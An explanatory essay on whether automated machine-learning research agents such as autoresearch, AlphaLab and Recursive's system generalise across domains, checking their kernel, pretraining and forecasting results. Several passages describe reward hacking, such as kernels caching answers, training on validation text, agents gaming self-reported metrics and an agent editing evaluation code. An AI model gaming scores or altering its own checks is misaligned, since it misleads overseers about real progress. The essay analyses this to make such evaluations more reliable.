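# How far automated machine-learning research agents generalise across domains

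## What these agents do and what it means for one to generalise

An automated research agent is a program that runs machine-learning experiments with little or no human help. A large language model, called the *base model*, reads code and earlier results and writes the next change to try. The rest of the program is the *harness*, which consists of the prompts, the tools (a terminal, a code editor, sometimes web search) and the ordinary code that launches experiments and records their scores.

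Developers have applied such agents to very different kinds of work, and several groups report that one agent can handle all of it. A typical example is AlphaLab, a system from the bank Morgan Stanley. Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *ALPHALAB* that it writes fast programs for graphics processors, trains small language models and forecasts road traffic, all with one pipeline and "without modification". It mainly ran on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since superseded, so its scores are a better guide to how such results work than to what agents can do now. Each of AlphaLab's three kinds of work is a *domain*, a family of tasks that share a kind of object to improve and a score. Whether success in three domains means that the agent generalises depends on the meaning of "generalises", a word developers use for at least four different claims.

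### The loop

The simplest well-known research agent is Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a small open-source project with three main files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and it stays fixed during the search. The second, `train.py`, contains a small language model and its training code, and the agent may rewrite any part of it. The third contains plain-language instructions that the user writes. Each experiment trains the model for exactly five minutes on a single graphics processor, then measures its prediction error in bits per byte (lower is better) on validation text it did not train on. The agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 in a night.

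One turn of the loop goes like this. The unedited script scores about 0.991 bits per byte, according to Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, who ran it on their own hardware. Suppose the agent guesses that the model would learn more in five minutes if it updated itself more often on smaller batches of text. It halves the batch size from 524,288 tokens (word fragments) to 262,144, saves the edit as a labelled snapshot and starts a training run. Say the score comes back as 0.986. The edit stays, and 0.986 becomes the number to beat. Next the agent adds layers to the model. The larger model gets through less text in its five minutes and scores 0.989, so the agent restores the previous version, notes the failure in a log and tries something else. (The scores after the first are invented for the example.)

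This is a *greedy loop*, which keeps a change only if it improves the score and otherwise reverts it. It holds one version at a time and never accepts a lower score in the hope of a later gain, so it can get stuck. More elaborate agents keep several versions and return to old ones. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) describes all these agents as having a search policy, which decides which candidate to work on and is simplest in the greedy loop, and a set of operators, which modify the candidate.

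Most of the changes these agents propose fail. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* ('The Karpathy Loop') that Karpathy left his agent running for two days, and about 20 of its 700 experiments produced changes that improved training. A success rate of about one in 35 is tolerable when an experiment takes five minutes and no human attention. Others have since run such agents at much larger scale. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs with 18 base models on a related training task, some lasting eight days, with eight high-end processors per run.

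Karpathy also claimed early on, in a post that Kahn quotes, that "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate" could go through the same process. Nothing in the loop refers to language models, so it can run on something else if the file and the score are swapped.

### What is new compared with older automated search

Machine-learning researchers automated this kind of trial and error long before language models could write code. *Hyperparameter optimisation* searches for good values of the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. *On Hyperparameter Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) breaks the process into a model with an objective, a search space, a search method and a way to evaluate each configuration. A person first defines the search space, usually as a bounded range for each setting, based on manual testing or knowledge of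 the field. *Neural architecture search* does the same for the structure of the network. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) describes a well-known version in which a design consists of 40 choices, each from a short menu of building blocks and connections. The method can find an excellent combination, but only from what is on the menu. The paper notes that prior knowledge shrinks the space and makes the search easier, but also introduces a human bias that may keep out truly new designs.

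The greedy rule is old too. Their survey already lists a hill-climbing method that moved step by step towards better architectures. A language model changes the set of possible moves. An agent that edits `train.py` can adjust the learning rate or write a new optimiser or loss function that nobody had listed in advance. Its search space is still limited by the files it may edit, the time allowed and what the base model tends to write.

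People disagree about how useful that freedom is. Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML (automated machine learning). According to Kahn, he replied that earlier architecture search was "totally useless by comparison" with a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments.

Ferreira and colleagues tested this disagreement. They extracted 14 hyperparameters from the autoresearch script, set a range for each, and gave every method the same 24 hours of training time, with three repetitions. An agent built on the open model Qwen3.5-27B and limited to these settings reached 0.9904 bits per byte, hardly better than the starting script. The same base model reached 0.9814 when it could edit the code freely. But the tree-structured Parzen estimator, a standard statistical method, reached 0.9768 using only the 14 settings. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.9770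 by editing code, a difference far smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On this task, the freedom to edit code helped the language models considerably but gave them no advantage over a good classical search method.

The result may be specific to a script that its author had already tuned well, where most of the remaining improvements could be numerical adjustments. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), a report from a company that builds a larger research agent, describes a search that started from the same script. One of the biggest gains came from a richer mechanism for short-context memory, which a search over values for 14 settings could not have found.

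### Three domains and their scores

A *GPU kernel* is a small program that tells a graphics processor (GPU) how to carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Software libraries supply ready-made kernels, but a purpose-built one can be faster, for instance because it merges two steps and so avoids sending an intermediate result to the processor's main memory and back. In AlphaLab's version of the task the agent receives an operation in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and must write a kernel that gives matching output in less time than PyTorch's own optimising compiler needs. The score is

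speedup = running time of the reference program ÷ running time of the new program

A kernel that takes 2.5 milliseconds where the reference takes 10 has a speedup of 4, and anything below 1 is a slowdown. The same kernel has a higher speedup when the reference is slower.

*Pretraining* is the stage at which a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. It also consumes most of the computing power in Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), the codebase from which he simplified autoresearch. The raw measure of error is the *loss*: the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. Its unit is the nat. Raw losses are hard to compare between models that cut text into tokens of different lengths, because a longer token is harder to guess and there are fewer of them. Bits per byte (bpb) corrects for this:

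bpb = loss in nats per token × log₂(e) ÷ average bytes per token

The factor log₂(e), about 1.443, converts nats to bits. A model with a loss of 3.0 on tokens that average 4.5 bytes scores 3.0 × 1.443 ÷ 4.5, or about 0.962 bits per byte. A model with a loss of 3.3 on tokens that average 4.95 bytes has the same score, so the two predict the text equally well. The correction does not account for differences in the text itself. When Karpathy changed nanochat's training data in March 2026, nanochat's *Leaderboard* warned that the new figures were not comparable with the old.

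A *time-series forecast* predicts future values of something that people measure at regular intervals. AlphaLab's data are hourly readings from 862 freeway sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, each a number between 0 and 1 for how occupied the road is, and the task is to predict the next 24 hours. The score is the root mean squared error:

RMSE = √( (1/N) × Σ (predicted value − actual value)² )

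Here N is the number of predictions and the sum runs over all of them. Squaring makes large errors count for more. Three errors of 0.02 give an RMSE of 0.02, while errors of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, with the same average size, give 0.0245. RMSE is in the units of whatever the sensors measure, so it needs to be compared with a baseline on the same data. On the freeway readings, Hogan and colleagues report that repeating the value from one week earlier gives an RMSE of about 0.0287.

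The three scores have no common scale, so a speedup of 4 can't be ranked against a 20% drop in RMSE until someone works out how hard each is to achieve. But a computer can produce each score automatically, as a single number, soon after the experiment ends. The loop depends on this property more than any other, and domains with very different subjects can share it. The similarity is partly a result of selection. Recursive chose its three benchmarks, which cover language-model training and GPU kernels, because they have clear metrics, relatively low variance and evaluators that its staff could harden against cheating.

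This kind of cheating is called *reward hacking*, which means raising the score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluation instead of doing the intended task. A kernel could store its answer on the first call and return it on the later calls that the evaluator times. A training script could let the model see the validation text. An agent can do this without intending to deceive, because a loop that keeps whatever improves the score will keep an exploit as readily as a real advance. Recursive had to remove some minor reward hacks from the best public autoresearch solution before comparing its own result with it.

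A score can also mislead when no agent has exploited a flaw. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on the bottlenecks of research agents, gives two reasons why agents score better on validation data than on held-out test data. One is reward hacking, in which agents game metrics that they report themselves. The other is that agents use the same validation data hundreds of times, both to guide the search and to pick the winner, and some winners are merely lucky. Hardening the evaluator addresses reward hacking, but correcting for luck requires fresh data or repeated runs.

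### Four meanings of "it generalises"

If an agent has done well on GPU kernels and its developers say that it generalises, they could mean any of the claims in the table below. A *campaign* is one complete run of the agent on one task, made up of many experiments.

| Claim | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Harness reuse: the same harness runs in a new domain and produces improvements there | Keep the harness fixed and record everything that people supply for the new domain. Compare the agent's result with the starting program and with a single answer from the same base model, counting every task attempted |
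| Search advantage: the same search method is still the best choice in the new domain | Run several search methods there with the same base model, starting program, evaluator and budget |
| Lesson transfer: what the agent learned in one domain helps it in another | Run two sets of campaigns in the new domain, identical except that one set starts with the agent's records from the old domain |
| Recipe transfer: a training recipe or kernel that the agent found still works at another scale, on other data or on other hardware | Freeze the recipe or kernel and measure it next to the baseline in the new setting, with no further search |

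Good scores in several domains are evidence only about harness reuse. They don't include a comparison with a rival search method, a comparison of campaigns with and without earlier lessons, or a test of a recipe in a new setting. Even for harness reuse, it is a separate problem how well results in a handful of domains predict results in the next one.

Most of the evidence also concerns harness reuse. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that one loop improved all three of the training recipes it started from. The idea has also worked outside machine learning. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, applied a variant of autoresearch to Liquid, his company's software for filling in web-page templates, and the blogger Willison (2026) recorded a version that ran 53% faster. But these are successes that people chose to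 publish, and they don't show how often the same harness failed to find an improvement. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) is unusual in reporting how many pipelines were targeted. A system named AutoResearch, after the same idea, improved the main metric on held-out data in 28 of 100. Human experts could steer that system, so the agent may not have achieved all 28 improvements alone.

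A harness can run in every domain and still use a search method that suits only some of them. The cleanest evidence comes from *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), which compared six agents on 18 research tasks from areas such as fairness, privacy and continual learning. All six used the same base model, code editor and budget of 100 experiments per run, so that only the strategy differed. Averaged over the tasks, the greedy loop and a far more complex tree search scored almost the same, at 0.192 and 0.193 on a normalised scale of improvement. Which did better seemed to depend on the task, with greedy search tending to win where many small edits helped and broader search where few did. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) gave classical hyperparameter optimisation and the greedy loop the same number of trials on four tabular datasets, and the classical method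 matched or beat the loop on three.

Lessons can transfer only if the agent carries something from one domain to the next, and often it carries nothing. AlphaLab records what it learns in a *playbook* that later experiments in the same campaign can use, but the playbook Hogan and colleagues describe starts out empty. Good results on kernels and on traffic could therefore both come from what the base model learned in its own training, without work in one domain helping the other. Recursive raises the same doubt about one of its own results. Its system built a competitive training setup from a naive starting point, but the underlying models may already have learned many of the public techniques involved. Comparing campaigns with and without records from earlier ones avoids this problem, because both use the same base model. *A-Train* (2026), an agent that speeds up model training, comes closer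 to carrying lessons over. It keeps a library of verified code changes from earlier searches and starts new searches from them. Its developers found that some optimisations recur "across workloads of shared structures", but such workloads are much more alike than kernels and traffic are.

Recipe transfer concerns what the agent produces, so it can be tested without running the agent. Karpathy's private version of autoresearch found its improvements on a 12-layer model. When he applied them to a 24-layer model, the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to nanochat's leaderboard. The same document records that the batch size did not carry over. About half a million tokens suited 12 layers, but a 26-layer model did better with a million, and Karpathy eventually wrote a rule that calculates the batch size from the depth.

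Hardware raises a similar difficulty because autoresearch limits training to five minutes. A faster processor can do more training in that time, so a different model may come out best. Karpathy acknowledges that the loop finds the best model for the user's own platform and that results are not comparable across platforms. Recursive did transfer a solution from Nvidia's H100 processor, where it ran the search, to the newer B200. The solution scored 0.9109 bits per byte there, against 0.9372 for the best public solution.

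Recipes found by automated search transferred successfully before language-model agents existed. In 2018, researchers ran an architecture search on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and reused the building blocks it found on the much larger ImageNet collection. According to Elsken and colleagues, this set a new state of the art on ImageNet. That search chose from a fixed set of options. Successful transfer is therefore evidence that the recipe is good, but only weak evidence that the agent that found it would do well in another domain.

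## What stays the same when the agent moves to a new domain

To judge a claim that a harness can be reused across domains, readers need a record of what people supplied for each one. AlphaLab is a convenient case because its designers put everything that depends on the domain into a separate set of files, called a *domain adapter*, which the rest of the program reads at the start of a campaign. Because of this separation, Hogan and colleagues can say that one pipeline handles very different tasks "without modification". The strength of that claim depends on what goes into the adapter, who writes it, and how much earlier experience it contains.

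### What the adapter contains

AlphaLab runs many copies of its base model in different roles and calls each copy an agent. All of them have the same core tools: a Unix shell, file reading and search, web search, a viewer for plots, and a command that launches a helper agent. The shell accounted for about half of all tool calls in one pretraining campaign. An agent can use it to compile a kernel, install a forecasting library or train a network, so the tool list can stay the same when the domain changes.

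The adapter has 11 files. A manifest defines the score, whether higher or lower is better, what an experiment consists of and which programs to start. A background document contains formulas, facts about the data and advice, and AlphaLab shows it to every agent throughout the campaign. The other nine files are prompts. Seven are for the research roles (Explorer, Builder, Critic, Tester, Strategist, Worker and Supervisor), and two are for the agents that customise an old adapter or write a new one.

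Although the file names are the same in every domain, their contents differ a great deal:

| | GPU kernels | Pretraining | Time series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Speedup over PyTorch's compiler | Bits per byte on validation text | RMSE |
| What an experiment must deliver | A kernel file | A modified training script | A forecasting class with one function to fit the model and one to predict |
| What the evaluator enforces | Output that matches the reference; the median running time of 100 runs | 20 minutes of training; fewer than 100 million parameters | Tests on successive later periods, with a gap after the training data |

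The background document can contain part of the answer. The pretraining version gave the formula for bits per byte and warned that the 220-gigabyte dataset was too large to read in full within 20 minutes. It also recommended models with 6 to 12 layers and a width of 512 to 768, and GPT-5.2's best model had 8 layers and a width of 512. According to Hogan and colleagues, an agent added this recommendation when it customised the adapter, so it doesn't necessarily reflect human help. But the recommendation was there before the first experiment, so finding a good size can't be credited entirely to the later search. The agents were free to ignore the recommendation, and GPT-5.2's second-best model had 24 layers.

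### A campaign from start to finish

AlphaLab starts by loading or creating an adapter. If the working directory already contains one from an earlier campaign, it loads that. If the user names a built-in domain, it copies the template for that domain, and an agent inspects a sample of the data and edits the files to fit. If the user types a free-text description such as "forecast exchange rates", an agent examines the data, searches the web and writes all 11 of the adapter's files.

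The Explorer then studies the task. It writes a checklist, works through it with small analysis programs, and leaves a file of findings for the agents that follow. On the traffic data, it found that a sensor's reading correlates more strongly with the reading a week earlier (0.95) than with the one a day earlier (0.87). A forecasting model would therefore need to see more than a week of history. The kernel domain had no such dataset to explore, so the Explorer listed the 200 available tasks, noted their input sizes, and chose an order in which to try optimisations.

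Next, AlphaLab builds its own evaluator, whereas most research agents are given one. A Builder writes the code that loads the data, splits it and computes the score. A Critic, which has not seen the Builder's reasoning, checks for scoring errors and for *leakage*, where information from the test data reaches the model. If the Critic finds a serious fault, the Builder tries again. Otherwise, a Tester writes and runs automated tests. The number of rounds needs a cap because a language model told to find faults will keep finding them.

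On the traffic task this took about 40 minutes. The Critic noticed that when little history was available, the input to a forecast could overlap with the hours the model had to predict. It also found a wrong constant in a secondary error measure. The Builder fixed both, and all 23 tests passed. The Critic also caught a more dangerous fault in the kernel evaluator, which passed the new kernel's output to the comparison function in the position meant for the reference output. This made the correctness check so lenient that it was almost useless.

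These examples show that the review finds real errors, but the Builder, Critic and Tester all run on the same base model. The Critic starts with a fresh context, so it doesn't inherit the Builder's reasoning from that campaign, but it is still prone to mistakes that the model tends to make every time. Weaker models can fail at this kind of work altogether. With GPT-5.1-mini, AlphaLab ran 33 pretraining experiments but never correctly implemented the conversion from nats to bits per byte, so it had no valid result.

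The last phase runs the experiments. The Dispatcher, an ordinary Python program, checks the processors every 30 seconds and hands out tasks without calling a language model. The Strategist decides what to try. Workers write the code for an experiment, analyse its results or repair it after a failure, with at most two repair attempts. After every five analysed experiments, the Strategist reads the leaderboard, the Workers' reports and the playbook, then proposes more experiments.

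After 15 experiments on traffic, for example, the Strategist proposed three new models and cancelled four that were waiting to run. It also wrote in the playbook that one family of models was the strongest so far and another was not competitive. Workers don't communicate with each other directly, so lessons from one reach the others through the playbook. The Strategist's prompt instructs it to explore freely while more than 20 experiments remain in the budget, then restricts it to refining the best candidates as the budget shrinks.

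AlphaLab's Supervisor steps in when more than 40% of recent experiments have failed, and it can edit the adapter's background document. It stepped in early in a kernel campaign, when over 45% of the first 15 experiments had failed. The Workers had assumed that the evaluator passed inputs to each kernel by position, but it passed them by name. The Supervisor added a note about this to the document, and the failure rate fell below 10% within three experiments. AlphaLab thus adapts to a domain during the campaign as well as before it.

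### How far "without modification" holds

AlphaLab organises research the same way for kernels, language models and traffic, using the same Dispatcher, tools, roles and order of phases. But each domain has its own score, evaluator, background document and instructions for every role, so most of what the agents read about the task is new.

More importantly, AlphaLab had a template adapter for each of its three headline domains before the reported campaigns began. Hogan and colleagues describe the adapters in their abstract as "generated by the model itself", but their appendix shows that AlphaLab comes with built-in adapters for time series, GPU kernels and language-model pretraining, which an agent could customise. They call these built-in adapters "hand-written" in the appendix, yet credit the language models with generating the domain adapters in a disclosure statement at the end of the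 main text. Both may be partly true, since the developers built the whole codebase with an AI coding assistant and the base models then rewrote parts of the templates for each task.

The templates also contained practical lessons. The developers say that built-in adapters accumulate guardrails over time, including one that forbids a PyTorch setting that makes many operations crash on H100 processors. Workers are also instructed to start with small batches and to handle missing values before training. Such advice is valuable when a campaign has only 50 experiments and a crash can use one up.

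The three headline results therefore show what AlphaLab can do in domains its developers had prepared for, but not how much the preparation contributed. The developers measured the effect of removing the exploration phase and the playbook, but did not remove the built-in adapters. A direct test would run the traffic task several times with the time-series template and several times with an adapter that an agent had written without seeing any template. Similar scores would make the claim of automatic adaptation much stronger.

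### The task without a built-in adapter

AlphaLab wrote a complete adapter itself for only one reported task, forecasting exchange rates. The data were eight series of daily rates against the US dollar over 6,071 business days, and the forecast horizon was 30 business days. Hogan and colleagues ran this campaign only with GPT-5.2.

The agent that wrote the adapter made several sensible choices. It decided to model daily changes in the rates instead of their levels, and to keep a gap between the training and test periods. It also chose the score by which AlphaLab would rank the experiments, the *Sharpe ratio*. This is a standard measure of how much a trading strategy earns relative to how much its returns vary:

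Sharpe ratio = (average return ÷ standard deviation of returns) × √(periods per year)

Analysts usually subtract the return on a safe investment before calculating the ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the average yearly gain is as large as the typical yearly fluctuation, and a negative ratio means that the strategy lost money. The evaluator bought a currency if the model predicted a rise over the next 30 days and sold it if the model predicted a fall, regardless of the size of the predicted change.

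When an agent adapts itself to a domain, it may also be deciding what counts as success there. The winning strategy, which had the highest Sharpe ratio, had an RMSE of 0.0121, while the strategies that lost money had RMSEs from 0.011 to 0.022. At least one money-losing model therefore made smaller forecasting errors than the winner. If the agent had used RMSE as its main score, as the built-in time-series adapter does, a different model would have come first.

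AlphaLab ran 43 experiments, of which 29 produced a valid Sharpe ratio. Twenty-two of these ratios were negative, the worst at −23.9. The seven positive ratios were 4.21, 2.78, 0.75, 0.70, 0.40, 0.12 and 0.08. Two simple statistical baselines scored about 0.16 and 0.17. The baseline scores were corrected for overlapping time periods, but those of the two best-ranked experiments were not, so the figures are not directly comparable.

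AlphaLab's own analysis flagged the two highest scores as unreliable. Each came from 40 trades, five in each of eight currencies, and the strategies had multiplied their bets five to eight times. In its report, the Worker warned against treating the results as evidence of a real advantage. The report on the third-ranked strategy included similar criticism, and also the point that the evaluation ignored trading costs.

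Forty trades can establish little, as a rough calculation shows. For a strategy with no skill, the unscaled ratio has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √n, where n is the number of independent trades. With 40 independent trades that is 0.16. A year contains about 8.4 periods of 30 business days, so scaling to a year multiplies the error by √8.4, or 2.9, and gives 0.46. If all eight currencies moved together, there would be only five independent trades and the error would be 1.3. The actual error lies between these two values, since the most closely related pair had a correlation of 0.80. The highest score that AlphaLab did not flag, 0.75, is less than two standard errors from zero even if all 40 trades were independent, and it was among the best of 29 attempts. The formula can't account for the 4.21 at the top of the table or the −23.9 at the bottom, and the latter suggests that the scores are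 noisier than the formula implies or that the evaluator has a fault.

The generated adapter worked well enough to run a full campaign. The Critic also caught a subtle leak during that campaign, in which a volatility measure used a closing price that would not have been known at the time of the forecast. AlphaLab found no convincing evidence of forecasting skill, but exchange rates are very hard to predict, and a campaign with an excellent adapter might have found none either. The task is therefore a poor test of the adapter. A better test would use a domain where good methods are known to succeed, so that a bad adapter would visibly worsen the results.

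Hogan and colleagues judge that the generated adapter was only modestly worse than the built-in ones, mainly because its prompts were more generic, though they did not test this by running the same task with both kinds. The agent could open the built-in adapters to see the required format, and one of those was for time series. The evaluator for exchange rates has the same design as the time-series one, with tests on successive later periods, a gap after the training data, and a forecasting class with a function to fit and a function to predict. The user could have selected the time-series adapter, but AlphaLab writes a new one whenever the request is in free text. The experiment therefore shows that the agent can adapt to a domain close to one it was prepared for, but does not test a domain unlike all three built-in ones.

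The developers have since become more cautious about letting the agents build evaluators. In Hogan and colleagues' presentation of AlphaLab at the AI Engineer World's Fair in mid-2026, Brendan Rappazzo mentioned some good results but also "cases where it's really failed", which had made the team wonder how real any of the results were. Version 2.0 uses a strict format like that of the machine-learning competition site Kaggle. The agents receive data and a description, submit finished models and see a public score, while the user sees a separate score on data that the agents never access. The team has built between 10 and 20 of these environments, and Rappazzo called building good ones "really, really hard work". This format should make the scores more trustworthy, but it also means people must again do some of the work of entering a new domain.

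### Two systems with evaluators supplied in advance

Recursive, the company whose system started from Karpathy's script, took the other route from the beginning. In June 2026 it reported results on three public benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the score measures | Previous best | Recursive's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat autoresearch | Bits per byte after five minutes of training (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
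| NanoGPT speedrun | Seconds of training needed to reach a validation loss of 3.28 | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| SOL-ExecBench | Average score on 235 GPU kernels, where 1.0 is the estimated optimum | 0.699 | 0.754 |

These baselines are harder to beat than AlphaLab's, most of which its own developers ran. The previous best on NanoChat came from a public project in which several dozen people and hundreds of their agents had worked on the same script, and Recursive re-measured that solution with 10 random seeds. People, often working with AI, had been trying to beat the NanoGPT record for more than a year, and the system improved it by under 3%. On the kernels, the system closed 18% of the remaining gap to the estimated optimum.

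On NanoChat, Recursive also restarted the search from much weaker code, a plain Transformer with a standard optimiser. The system improved it from 1.059 to 0.9344 bits per byte, slightly better than the public project's solution but well short of the 0.9109 from the tuned script. The search can therefore make large gains without carefully prepared starting code, even if some of the techniques were already in the base models' training data.

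Two of the three benchmarks involve training small language models quickly, so the three are less varied than they might seem. For the kernels, the company added profiling tools, which show where a program spends its time, but otherwise used the same system. In a July 2026 talk, Recursive's Richard Socher said that nobody on the team had spent a career writing kernels. If so, expert advice in the prompts is unlikely to explain the gains on SOL-ExecBench. However, people did help with checking, as the team worked with Nvidia to make sure the kernels contained no reward hacks.

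Choosing benchmarks that allow this kind of checking is good practice for showing that an improvement is real, but it limits the claim to domains where someone has already largely defined success. AlphaLab tried a harder version of the problem with exchange rates, where an agent had to decide what to measure, and the results were much less convincing.

*The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim for an older system from the Chinese company Baidu, which uses a different search method. The agent generates a varied set of solutions, then evolves them in separate populations, combining and altering the better ones and occasionally exchanging solutions between populations. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the base model, it won medals in 43.56% of 75 past Kaggle competitions. On 10 programming-contest problems that have no known exact solution, it averaged 1976.3 points. It also produced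 kernels that ran 2.08 to 20.77 times as fast as the output of PyTorch's compiler.

FM Agent had a higher average contest score than a specialised agent that ran on the same base model and had knowledge of such contests built in, which averaged 1879.3. FM Agent's advantage came entirely from the long contests. In the short ones, the specialised agent was slightly ahead, at 2284.8 against 2250.8. General search can evidently compete with a purpose-built agent, but ten problems are too few to show when.

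Li and colleagues state that no human intervened in the optimisation on these benchmarks, but this leaves out the work people did beforehand. FM Agent uses evaluators designed for each domain, and for the kernels the team selected a subset of the hardest tasks, tightened the permitted numerical error from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ and lengthened the timing runs. Those changes probably made the test more reliable, but they are also domain-specific work that the phrase "without human intervention" can obscure.

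### What to ask about each domain

When developers report that one agent works in several domains, five questions help to establish what they changed between them.

- Who wrote the prompts and background documents, and after how many earlier runs in that domain? The most useful evidence is the complete set of files as they stood before the campaign. AlphaLab's repository includes its adapters, and its Supervisor records each edit in version control, so it is possible to separate advice that was there at the start from advice that the system added later.

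- Did the agent have the same tools, and did they all work? AlphaLab's agents had the same core tools everywhere, but CUTLASS, a library of templates for fast matrix multiplication, was incomplete on the machine that they used. Kernel experiments that depended on it failed, for a reason that had nothing to do with the agent's grasp of the domain.

- Who built the evaluator, who checked it, and could the agent change it during the search? Karpathy's autoresearch keeps the scoring file fixed. In AlphaLab's pretraining campaign, a Worker that was trying to repair an experiment introduced an indentation error into the evaluation code, and every later experiment crashed until the Supervisor found the line. By then the budget was gone. A crash is at least easy to notice, whereas an edit that loosened a check could have raised the scores without anyone realising.

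- How much time and computing power did each domain receive? AlphaLab used four H100 processors throughout and nominally allowed 50 experiments per campaign. A single experiment could last 20 minutes in pretraining and two hours in the other two domains. The limit of 50 was also less uniform than it sounds. The kernel results cover 119 tasks for GPT-5.2 and 87 for Claude Opus 4.6, and a pretraining campaign with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran 76 experiments.

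- What did people fix, restart or leave out? Hogan and colleagues ran the reported campaigns without human guidance, but they estimate that about one in five would have benefited from it. They also ran campaigns on a fourth kind of data, electricity use, which does not appear among the headline results. In one of these, 55% of the experiments failed, and a manual review found several errors so low that the models had probably seen information from the test period. AlphaLab's progress reports had flagged these scores, but nothing removed them from the results automatically.

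## Checking a GPU kernel result

AlphaLab's main kernel result is that programs written with GPT-5.2 ran on average 4.4 times as fast as the output of `torch.compile`, PyTorch's optimising compiler. How much this means depends on which tasks were averaged, how fast the reference programs were, what kind of average was used, and whether the tests would have caught a kernel that skipped the required computation. Hogan and colleagues publish enough numbers to check most of these points.

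### KernelBench and its score

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) collected 250 PyTorch programs in *KernelBench* and asked language models to make them faster. AlphaLab worked on only the first two of the benchmark's three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication or a convolution (the sliding filter used in image models). Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, which a good kernel can merge into one. Level 3 has 50 whole networks.

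For each task, the model receives a PyTorch program and a function that generates its inputs, and it may replace any of the program's operations with its own kernels. The evaluator runs the original program and the model's version on five sets of random inputs and checks that the outputs agree within a tolerance. It then averages each version's running time over 100 runs.

Five inputs seem to be enough, since Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs each and found none that passed on some and failed on others. A bigger gap is that the test varies only the numbers in the input and keeps its size and shape fixed, so a kernel that works only for that shape still passes.

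The benchmark's score combines correctness and speed:

fast_p = number of tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above p ÷ number of tasks

If a model produces correct kernels for 60 of 100 tasks and 40 of them run faster than the reference, its fast_0 is 60% and its fast_1 is 40%. A model can't raise its score by skipping hard tasks, because every task stays in the denominator.

The two common reference programs are plain PyTorch and `torch.compile`. Plain PyTorch runs one operation at a time and calls a ready-made library kernel for each. `torch.compile` first analyses the whole program and merges operations where it can, which usually makes it faster than plain PyTorch on level 2. On level 1 there is little to merge, and the compiled program has an overhead on each call that can make small operations slower. With one attempt per task, DeepSeek R1, a model from early 2025, beat plain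 PyTorch on 12% of level-1 tasks and `torch.compile` on 38%.

AlphaLab's results have the same pattern. Hogan and colleagues call `torch.compile` the harder baseline, yet 82% of GPT-5.2's correct level-1 kernels beat it and only 66% beat plain PyTorch. Over both levels, the mean speedup was 4.40 against `torch.compile` and 3.47 against plain PyTorch. PyTorch users can try both and keep the faster one, so the strictest baseline would be whichever is faster on each task. The paper doesn't give the mean speedup against that baseline, but it could not be higher than 3.47.

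### The tasks that the average leaves out

GPT-5.2 attempted 119 of the 200 tasks and produced a correct kernel for 110. Hogan and colleagues calculate fast_1 as a share of the correct kernels, whereas KernelBench uses all tasks. The choice matters a great deal:

| Kernels that beat plain PyTorch | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, share of correct kernels | 66% (40 of 61) | 88% (43 of 49) |
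| GPT-5.2, share of attempted tasks | 62% (40 of 65) | 80% (43 of 54) |
| GPT-5.2, share of all tasks | 40% (40 of 100) | 43% (43 of 100) |
| DeepSeek R1 with ten calls per task, share of all tasks | 43% | 72% |

By KernelBench's own definition, AlphaLab scored lower on both levels than a much older model that had ten calls per task and received error messages and timing data between calls. The AlphaLab paper also seems to mix the definitions in places. Its "50–82%" range for level 1 against `torch.compile` matches GPT-5.2's 50 winning kernels as a share of 100 tasks and then as a share of 61 correct kernels.

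The tasks AlphaLab skipped were not a random sample, although counting them all as failures is harsh given its limited budget. Early in the campaign, GPT-5.2's convolution kernels ran at 0.05 to 0.73 times the speed of the compiled reference, which calls a library that Nvidia's engineers have tuned for years. The Strategist then wrote in the playbook that Workers should not attempt convolutions, and it cancelled the ones in the queue. This was a sensible use of the budget, but it also kept likely losses out of the average. Level 1 has at least 34 convolution tasks, and many level-2 tasks also include a convolution.

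The two systems also ran on different processors, R1 on an L40S and AlphaLab on an H100. Ouyang and colleagues found that hardware alone can change the score. The kernels R1 wrote for level 2 in one attempt beat plain PyTorch on 36% of tasks on the L40S and 47% on an A10G. The three-point gap on level 1 is therefore too small to show which system is better. The gap on level 2 is larger, but GPT-5.2 never tried 46 of those tasks, so that gap doesn't show which is better either.

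Tasks without a correct kernel can also be counted as a speedup of 1, on the assumption that the user keeps the reference program. Counting the 90 such tasks this way lowers AlphaLab's mean speedup against `torch.compile` from 4.40 to about 2.9. By contrast, on 54 tasks that Hogan and colleagues chose because both base models had solved them, the mean rises to 5.17 for GPT-5.2 and from 4.00 to 4.63 for Claude Opus 4.6.

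### How a few kernels can set the average

A few very large speedups can dominate an arithmetic mean. Suppose that 100 kernels run as fast as the reference and four run 90 times as fast. The mean speedup is (100 × 1 + 4 × 90) ÷ 104, or about 4.4, although 96% of the kernels are no faster than the reference.

The geometric mean multiplies the n speedups together and takes the nth root:

geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

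The geometric mean for the same 104 kernels is 90^(4/104), or about 1.19. It also gives equal weight to gains and losses, so if one kernel doubles the speed and another halves it, their geometric mean is 1. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, which looks like progress.

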